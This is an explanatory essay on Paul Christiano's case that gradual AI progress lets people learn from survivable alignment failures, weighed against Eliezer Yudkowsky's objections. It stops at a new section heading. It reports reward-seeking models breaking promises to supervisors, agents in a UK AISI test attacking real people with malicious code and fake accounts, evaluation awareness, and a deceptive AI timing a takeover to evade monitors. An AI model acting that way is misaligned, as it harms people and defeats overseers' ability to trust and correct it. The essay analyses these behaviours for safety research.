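# Paul Christiano's argument that gradual AI progress exposes alignment failures early

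## What Christiano claims and what he and Yudkowsky agree on

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He expects AI to grow more capable gradually, so that systems too weak to overpower humanity will exist before systems strong enough to do it. People could then observe alignment failures they can survive, use the weaker systems to help work out the causes, and have fixes ready before the stronger ones arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, thinks this hope is mostly mistaken. He believes many of the deadly failures appear only once a system is dangerous, when it is too late to try again.

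Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing how it breaks and fixing it. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how far that approach will work for AI.

### Alignment, successors and takeoff

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, even when it could do otherwise without being noticed. The last condition is the hard part. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent can fix the program or quietly rewrite the tests. If it fixes the program only because somebody is reading the log, it is not aligned. In Christiano's usage, a system that tries to do what its operator wants but botches the job is incompetent rather than misaligned.

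A predecessor is a weaker AI system, and its successor is the stronger one that developers build after it, often with the predecessor's help. The labels are relative, so this year's best model is the successor of last year's and will be the predecessor of next year's.

Takeoff is the transition from AI roughly like today's to AI that transforms society. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter for newcomers, distinguishes takeoff speed, which is how quickly things change once transformative AI arrives, from timelines, which are forecasts of when it will arrive. The chapter also lists speed and continuity as separate factors. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, but the takeoff as a whole can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a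 millimetre away. The blog was discussing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy now grows at roughly 3%. In a fast takeoff, AI jumps from having modest impact to being able to overpower humanity, with little in between. Yudkowsky described a fast takeoff in 2021 in which growth continues at 5% a year and then everybody dies.

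### The two authors and their texts

Christiano writes on his website that he has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley and ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

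As of late 2026, Christiano is executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded that looks for ways to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He recuses himself from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI in his government role.

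Christiano expects AI progress to be gradual, but he still worries about it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there is a meaningful risk of AI capabilities accelerating into a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By mid-November, Constantin (2026) had reported a higher number in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, though a takeover "next year" may not be quite the event whose probability Christiano estimated in September.

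Christiano developed the argument over a decade. Its assumption about technology goes back to "Prosaic AI alignment", a November 2016 blog post. In it he proposed that people might build human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, chiefly reinforcement learning (training by reward), without any new insight into how intelligence works. He concluded that alignment researchers could start at once, since they already knew roughly what they would have to align. Although the post helped found the argument, Christiano showed little confidence in it about learning from AI systems as they arrive. He thought that having a human-level AI might let researchers work several times more efficiently, but would not take them from having no idea to having a solution.

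Christiano (2018) made the case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018. He argued that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version of it. That year he also set out iterated amplification, a scheme in which a human, helped by copies of the current AI, trains the next one, and the process repeats. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* line by line in a chat session that turned into a live debate with Christiano. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the wider exchange and reports that Christiano, despite the label "gradualist", still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

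In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the broad competence of a human, to kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists nineteen points of agreement and twenty-seven of disagreement. The reply is the closest he has come to a full statement of his argument, but it falls well short of one, and he headed the disagreements "Mostly stated without argument". He has never set out the whole case in one place, so anyone who wants to test it has to assemble it first.

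### The argument in four premises

1. Capability rises continuously, so that systems somewhat too weak to overpower humanity come before systems that can.
2. The failures of dangerous systems appear in weaker ones, or researchers can produce them there.
3. Weaker AIs help people to find and fix those failures.
4. The fixes arrive, and developers use them, before the dangerous system runs.

If all four hold, by the time the first dangerous system arrives, people will have seen their alignment method fail on earlier systems and fixed it.

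Christiano has written most about premise 1, and several of the disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* support it. He writes that developers keep training their systems as intelligence increases, so current practice doesn't require a sudden leap from low intelligence to high. He expects AI that improves AI to do research and development much as humans do, getting gradually better at it, with no special threshold at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He also doesn't expect an AI to lie low and conceal what it can do, because training constantly selects for systems that do impressive things. By the time some AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he expects other AIs either to have radically advanced human research or to "kill humans in more boring ways". Gradual progress means weaker systems arrive before stronger ones, but a system too weak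 to develop nanotechnology can still be lethal.

Premise 2 includes an "or" because Christiano does not need every failure to appear unprompted. He points out that researchers already have toy models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding a network's internals that they cannot yet meet, so they can run experiments and tell whether they are improving. He also discusses one of Yudkowsky's examples, deceptive alignment, in which a system with other aims behaves as intended to avoid correction. He argues that people can study this problem in advance and, if they solve it, go on to the others. If they fail, they will not notice the other problems, but he says they were going to die anyway.

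The main support for premise 3 is a forecast about timing. Christiano expects AIs to become useful for generating ideas, spotting problems in them and proposing changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that once they can double it, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research, so that help with safety grows alongside the danger. He agrees with Yudkowsky that this does not make the problem go away, because if humans cannot solve alignment, it is unclear why AIs would. The hope has lasted longer than most of the particular techniques. In the introduction to a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to work out the solution during the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress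 that could follow once AIs do AI research.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, but Christiano's 2022 reply doesn't argue that the premise is likely to be true, and some of his concessions there count against it. He writes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. In 2019 he put the chance that humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes at about even, but he lowered it after watching the response to COVID. He distinguishes the scientific problem of finding a method from the institutional problem of getting people to find and use one. The lack of outside pressure, he says, makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but doesn't affect the scientific one nearly as much. He seems to argue that timely repair is possible without saying how likely it is.

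### Learning from weaker AIs and relying on them

Premise 2 is that people learn from the failures of weaker AIs, and premise 3 is that weaker AIs detect failures in stronger ones. They are easy to confuse because both involve weaker AIs doing something useful for safety, but they need different evidence.

People can learn from the failures of an earlier, weaker AI system without trusting it, as long as it misbehaves where they can see it and in ways that resemble what a dangerous system would do. Using it to inspect a more capable system requires trust, because it must be able to find that system's faults and report them honestly.

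Evidence for one claim can weaken the other. If researchers catch the coding agent rewriting its own tests, they learn about a kind of failure and can look for its cause. They also have a good reason not to let that agent check whether its successor rewrites tests. A predecessor with no known failures would be a better choice for that job, but researchers would learn much less from it about how alignment fails.

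Developers might find and repair an earlier AI's faults before using it as an inspector, though they would have to be right that the repair worked. In 2022, Christiano suggested relying less on the inspector's goodwill. He argued that developers can use ordinary training to search for an AI that raises compelling objections to another AI's proposals, whatever incentives AIs have in general. People would still have to judge which objections are good. He argues that this is feasible because checking an answer is much easier than producing one in almost any field of research.

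### What both men accept

A reader who knows Christiano only as the more hopeful of the pair may find his list of agreements rather bleak.

- Powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. It may happen as an abrupt coup, with little opportunity to resist.
- There may be no clear alarm. Christiano thinks catastrophically risky systems could exist soon, and doubts that a strong consensus about the danger will form before they pose a meaningful risk of extinction or something like it every year. Even with a consensus, the world might respond in a totally unproductive way.
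- Current plans are inadequate. Christiano says that none has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration and modification, and that many projects meant to help make no progress on the key difficulties. Yudkowsky is harsher and calls the field unproductive on its lethal problems.
- Simply not building powerful AI is a hard policy to carry out, since it takes international coordination of a kind that has often failed when the stakes were plainer.
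- Alignment must be right on the first critical try.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also agree more about speed than the words "slow" and "fast" suggest. Christiano expects that once AI has a large impact on the world, it will take years rather than decades to transform the world beyond recognition, with a real chance that it takes only months.

"First critical try" is Yudkowsky's term for the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone, when nobody can correct a failure afterwards. The system need not be all-powerful, and one example he lists in *AGI Ruin* is a system that can break out onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. Christiano agrees that a failure at that stage can't be corrected, but he accuses Yudkowsky of sliding from this to the much stronger claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand.

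This charge is not quite fair to *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky grants there that people "can gather all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems. He even thinks humanity could solve alignment by trial and error if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But people can be sure of surviving their failures only on passively safe systems, which are too weak to do catastrophic harm even if misaligned. He expects many of the problems of superintelligence not to arise naturally in these systems, and he expects patches that work on them to break later. Christiano thinks experiments on such systems can teach people much of what they need to know before the critical try.

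## Will there be a slightly weaker AI before the dangerous one?

Experiments on weaker systems help only if such systems exist and people get time to study them. Christiano expects weaker systems to exist mostly because of how people develop and sell technology in general.

### Why the worse version comes first

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Christiano observes that a crude version of something is easier to build than a good one. He adds that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be worth a fortune, so somebody will build it as soon as they can. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argues, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much and training an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. They would have had six months of enormous profits. He thinks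 the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

If Christiano is right, the world will already look very strange when the most powerful systems arrive. To capture this, he defines slow takeoff as a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. That is still quick by other standards. The research project AI Impacts notes that Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, reserves "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries and calls a takeoff of months or years "moderate".

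World output is a poor gauge of premise 1, though, because AI can improve steadily for years before it noticeably affects the total. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes this point by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. For example, suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year while the rest stays constant. After about four and a half years, total output has grown by only half, but it doubles over the next year. Christiano's measure would count this as a fast takeoff, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

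### Chimpanzees, Bitcoin and the Wright Flyer

The best-known argument against gradual progress compares humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are broadly similar, but only humans build nuclear plants. If AI develops in the same way, the last system before the dangerous one might be too weak to be much use in research.

Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Evolution gradually changes the traits it selects for, but other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects AI to become more useful without big jumps.

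When Yudkowsky responded to the essay in 2021, he accepted that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science, but he thought the example was still relevant to how minds work. He argued that a fairly small genetic change turned an animal suited to a chimpanzee's problems into one that could eventually build spaceships. Small changes can therefore have enormous effects, and AI developers may come across such a change.

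He also objected that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact on the world. He asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Wright Flyer weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

Christiano expects gradual change in quantities that many people are working hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who took part in a follow-up discussion, explained that the Wright Flyer fits this view because the first flight had little effect on the travel industry. Hardly anybody was competing over how high a machine could fly, so his view allows for a sudden jump in that measure.

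The answer depends heavily on how crowded the field is. Yudkowsky thinks somebody could spend a billion dollars on the crucial route to AGI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it, and that the dangerous system may be an odd prototype outside the mainstream of a huge industry. Christiano agrees that neglected areas can produce leaps. He attributed the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to a large laboratory entering a field of individual programmers. He expected such opportunities to disappear as spending on AI research rose towards trillions of dollars, though he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending jumped from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

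Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument seems right about usefulness. But if traits that nobody selects for can change abruptly, as he argues, then so might an AI's ability to overpower humanity, which developers aren't trying to improve. That ability probably depends on skills they are trying to improve, such as programming and planning. This should limit how far it can jump, but it doesn't guarantee that the ability will rise in step with those skills.

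### Thresholds in feedback loops

Yudkowsky's remaining objection concerns AI that improves AI. He compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, where the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. The reaction dies out if the factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Raising the factor by 0.2%, from 0.999 to 1.001, makes the neutron population nearly 500 million times larger after 10,000 generations. It ends at about 22,000 times its starting size instead of about 0.00005 times.

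The example also partly supports Christiano, because growth just above the threshold is slow. At a factor of 1.0001 the population takes about 6,900 generations to double, and at 1.001 it takes about 690. Christiano similarly claims that there will be AI that is mediocre at improving itself before there is AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky didn't deny this, but said the mediocre AI might come a month before the great one, or an hour. Neutron generations pass in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas each round of AI research includes experiments and training runs, so we can't infer from the comparison alone how long the mediocre stage will last.

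Christiano argued separately that the period with slightly weaker AI will last a while. Human researchers are already improving AI, and AI adds to their progress, only a little at first. He expects AI to overtake the humans when it improves AI about as fast as they do, and he guessed that the next doubling of AI's impact would then take around a year rather than weeks. He asked why AI would overtake them only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. He said that culture overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, and that nobody should have expected this to happen only once culture was infinitely fast.

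Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could compare such speeds, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. Christiano suggested the fall in computing power needed for a fixed task, or the rating points that Go programs gain per year. These measures work well enough for Go, but Christiano admitted that combining progress across many tasks into one number is harder.

Christiano named a case in which his argument fails. If people can't or won't use AI for AI research, and that later changes, he thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely. By then, capable systems would have accumulated unused, and nobody would have seen a mediocre version in use.

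Christiano was blunter by 2022. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp gains "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and finds the claims about hard thresholds much less plausible than the claims about speed. He also objects that Yudkowsky appears to expect extremely fast self-improvement before AI makes superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment research. This objection has some force, because it would be odd for an AI that good at AI research to have no comparable skill in neighbouring fields.

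### How short a gradual takeoff can be

Suppose AI takes 12 months to double the speed of AI research, then 6 months to double it again, then 3, and so on. Christiano used these figures in the 2021 debate. The whole endless series adds up to 24 months:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24

The first three doublings take 21 months, and all the later ones together take only three more. After ten doublings, research is running about a thousand times as fast as at the start, and the series ends about 17 hours later. Real research would hit limits before then, since experiments need chips and take time. But even the early doublings could leave too little time to learn from failures. A team that needs six months to trace a failure and test a repair can do so during the first doubling. If it starts after the second, it finishes just as the series ends, unless AI has sped up its work too.

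All of this is consistent with Christiano's views, since he thought in 2022 that AI could easily go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

### Weaker does not mean harmless

Christiano's "more boring ways" of killing humans could include hacked weapons or an engineered disease, so gradual progress gives little comfort by itself. To learn safely, people need to study a system that can't yet kill everyone. However gradually capability rises, some system will be the first that could. Small steps make that system similar to its predecessor, so lessons from the predecessor are more likely to apply, provided that failures appear as gradually as capabilities do, which is a separate question. Small steps also make the danger easier to miss, because the first lethal system may look to its developers like another modest upgrade.

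### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a good part of 2021 looking for something to bet on, and found one clear disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold within its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

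Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 OpenAI announced, in a statement Willison reproduced on his blog, that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. According to a comment under the 2022 post, the market on the question at the forecasting site Manifold resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model got gold on the last Olympiad.

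Christiano had explained beforehand how he would interpret losing the bet. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so he earned one "bit" of credit as a forecaster. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit. He also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the smooth growth of AI models. That would be a large update given his warning in the same post that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

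Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained what had gone wrong with his forecast in a comment on the Manifold page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew well, though this had mainly affected his early guesses, which he revised within days. Public progress in AI mathematics had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had thought a traditional theorem prover might win gold in an easy year, but had doubted that language models would solve hard problems that required improvisation.

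Christiano lost a bet about when AI would win gold, but premise 1 is about whether a slightly weaker AI comes first, and in this case one did. Google DeepMind had reported a system that performed at silver-medal level a year before the gold. One contest with fixed medal grades is weak evidence about AI in general, and both men had thought gold by 2025 unlikely.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had also discussed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. In 2021 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought that order of events would fit his picture of the future better than Christiano's. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found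 with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

The proof came first, since world economic growth is still far below 7%. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for this, but less than it first appears. Christiano had said in the same exchange that this order wouldn't surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth only fairly late in the process. The result strengthens the case against using world output to measure AI progress.

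### Christiano's forecast in September 2026

When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, Christiano wrote that AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. He called his forecast extremely uncertain. OpenAI had predicted that it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months.

He next describes the feedback loop from the 2021 debate. Once AI does all the research, better algorithms directly produce more and better AI researchers, who find better algorithms. He thinks this loop might be strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, though he calls the evidence very uncertain. If it is, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligent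 AI, and that such rapid progress would make alignment technically harder and raise the stakes.

This is compatible with "Takeoff speeds", because it doesn't require a leap from feeble AI to superintelligence. It is much harder to reconcile with the 2018 measure. Suppose full automation came in September 2027, superintelligence six months later, and a doubling of world output within the following year. A four-year doubling would have come first only if output grew by more than 80% between September 2026 and March 2028. Otherwise, this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own definition. It could still count as slow if construction, regulation and other delays held back world output for several years after superintelligence arrived.

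The weaker predecessors would still exist, but people would have very little time with each. Nearly a decade of algorithmic progress in six months is almost twenty times the average pace since the Transformer. If model releases sped up by the same factor, a six-month gap between models would shrink to about ten days.

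## Do alignment failures show up before they are lethal?

Weaker systems are of little use to researchers if they fail differently from the lethal one or fail without anybody noticing. Yudkowsky argues for this possibility in four of the numbered points in *AGI Ruin*. Most of what he says there would still apply if capability rose smoothly, so Christiano can't answer it just by showing that takeoff would be gradual.

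### Problems that arrive late

Developers train a model by letting it act, scoring the result and adjusting the model. Point 10 is that they can't safely do this with acts that would kill the people doing the scoring. They have to train the model in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones, which may look very different.

Point 12 gives a reason to doubt that it will carry over. A more intelligent system has new options in the outside world and probably new ways of thinking. A problem can therefore be absent in a less intelligent system, or disappear after a patch and come back later.

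Point 14 concerns one of those new options, killing the programmers and taking over. A weak system has no realistic chance of doing this, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. Researchers could stage a fake opportunity and train the model to refuse it, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce local patches that would almost certainly fail in a superintelligence. He adds that the programmers will also face an unfamiliar situation, in which their methods may stop working.

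In point 13, Yudkowsky estimates how many problems might arrive late. Suppose superintelligence brings 20 alignment problems, including deceptive alignment, ordered by when they first appear as AI grows more capable. With no other information about where deception falls in that order, Yudkowsky guesses that it is near the middle. About ten problems would then first appear in systems that can already deceive the people looking for them.

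This is a very rough guess. If deception is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, an average of 9.5 problems come after it, with a one-in-four chance of at least 15 and a one-in-four chance of four or fewer. A problem that appears after deception may still appear before the system becomes lethal. A model may lie well about its test results and still be unable to overpower anybody, so researchers might have a long time to study dishonest systems that they can survive.

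Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could deliberately produce some of the later problems early. For this to work, they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in the laboratory, and find fixes that still work when the real problems arrive. Makers of flu vaccines also choose strains months ahead and hope that the immunity carries over to whatever is circulating in winter, but they can try again the next year if it doesn't.

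### Why a careful deceiver would wait

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky gave a reason why a deceptive system's failures might not show up gradually. He argued that an AI that can hide 95% of its actions knows that people would catch it, so it waits to act until it can hide all of them.

Suppose a takeover needs 20 steps, and people would stop it if they noticed any of them. If the AI has a 95% chance of hiding each step, independently of the others, its chance of hiding all 20 is about 36%. At 99.9% per step, that chance rises to about 98%. A small improvement in concealment therefore takes the attempt from likely to fail to likely to succeed, and the first attempt that people see could be the one that succeeds.

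However, an AI will wait until it is likely to succeed only if it judges its own abilities well, has aims that are worth waiting for, and expects to get another chance. A model that its developers will replace in a few months might do better to try now, even at poor odds. Weak systems are unlikely to all meet these conditions, so people will probably see some failed attempts. But the systems they catch will tend to be clumsy or impatient, and training against those failures may do little about a more patient system.

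### Christiano's replies

Both men accept that people can learn from experiments before the first critical try. They disagree about whether those experiments would cover the right failures and lead to fixes that last.

Christiano points out that training selects for impressive work, which is a good reason to expect that people will see roughly what a system can do, at least on the tasks developers train it for. It is a much weaker reason to expect that they will see why the system does those tasks. For example, training would reward both a coding agent that wants to help its users and one that wants influence and has worked out that good code stops developers from retraining it, because both write good code.

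Christiano concedes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (point 15 of his agreements) that, at some level of capability, a very wide range of motives would lead an AI to perform well in training, because performing well preserves its influence over the world.

If training is continuous, as Christiano argues, developers can replace a patch that breaks in one model before they build the next. This is a fair answer to point 12 when the failure is visible, but a weaker one to point 14, because a small gain in ability can open up a new option. A bank clerk who holds one of a vault's two keys can't rob it alone. Getting the second key doesn't change her skills, but her managers have never seen how she behaves when she could rob the vault.

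Christiano says that the problems deception hides hardly change the overall odds of success, because failing to solve deception would be fatal anyway. Those odds are the chance of solving deception multiplied by the chance of solving everything else once deception is solved. Hidden problems don't affect the first number, but they may lower the second, because researchers can start on them only late. Ten problems that take three months each would take two and a half years to solve one at a time, longer than the 24-month takeoff in the earlier example. Researchers could work on several at once, though, and one good fix might deal with more than one problem.

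Researchers would also need to know that they had solved deception. An honest model and a skilled deceiver can give the same answers on a test, so they would need other evidence, such as a test the model can't recognise as a test or a reliable way to read its aims from its internal workings.

Although Christiano's case rests on learning from experience, he concedes in his ninth point of agreement that ordinary feedback won't be enough. He expects some of the highest-level questions to depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because companies can succeed commercially without solving alignment.

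### A failure that grew during training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the task its developers intended. The difference is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same behaviour whenever the automatic grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the grader. They took four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, and trained two versions of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version's documents, the grader preferred one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other version's documents swapped these preferences. If both versions side with the grader,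 the model is probably responding to what it thinks will earn reward.

The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. Their behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

They then tested honesty on the earliest and latest checkpoints. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

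| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The honesty column should worry anyone who relies on tests. A developer who looked only at those results would see promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and might think that training had made the model more honest. In the other column, the model breaks its promise more than twice as often as before.

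Christiano can point out that this failure grew during training, in a model nobody thinks could overpower humanity, and that researchers found a way to measure it. That is close to what premise 2 predicts. Yudkowsky can reply that the model learned to behave well when it thought good behaviour would be rewarded, and that a dangerous system could pass its tests in the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and only the latter would be deceptive alignment.

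The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that their method will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had implanted its beliefs. The method could therefore fail on the models for which researchers need it most.

### Fewer attacks and more suspicion

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI had given several models a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some safety filters off. According to its *Incident Report*, this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to the company's model Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 runs in total. In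 the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

The agent had wrongly described the maintainer as a simulated character. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack as well reduced the attacks to 3 runs out of 25.

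Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model to judge an act is therefore a poor way to predict whether the model will carry it out.

The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

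| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
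| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

On Christiano's view, this looks like people learning from a failure they can survive. Researchers caught the behaviour, reproduced it and studied the models' justifications for it, and later Claude models almost never attacked. But those models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

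Yudkowsky could add that GPT-5.5's perfect score means little, since the model held back mainly because of practical obstacles. Its more capable successors attacked in 7% and then 32% of runs, which is roughly what we would expect if GPT-5.5 had the same inclination but less ability to act on it. Even so, anyone who read GPT-5.5's reasoning would have had some warning.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought no real people were involved, though the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

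Christiano addressed the problem in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, an annual Toronto series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In a later lecture, covered in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

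His remarks make his 2022 reply about deception harder to rely on, because researchers need tests to know when they have solved deception. But evaluation awareness has also shown up before it is lethal. Researchers can count it fairly easily when models mention it in their written reasoning, but models don't always do so. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. In around 5% of sampled training episodes, the monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Tools like this could give Christiano the independent check he needs, if they remain reliable in stronger models.

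### Safe because they are weak

Developers already use evidence from earlier models to argue that new ones are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in current ones. Another of its arguments draws on training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, the kind of laboratory work that Yudkowsky's conditions describe. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

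Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that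 Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change.

If METR is right, today's models are close to what Yudkowsky calls passively safe, and this is the period in which Christiano wants people to learn. But a model that is safe because it is weak gives little evidence about how a more powerful successor will behave. That successor may need better safeguards before anyone can show that the old ones were inadequate.

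## Can weaker AIs fix their successors in time?

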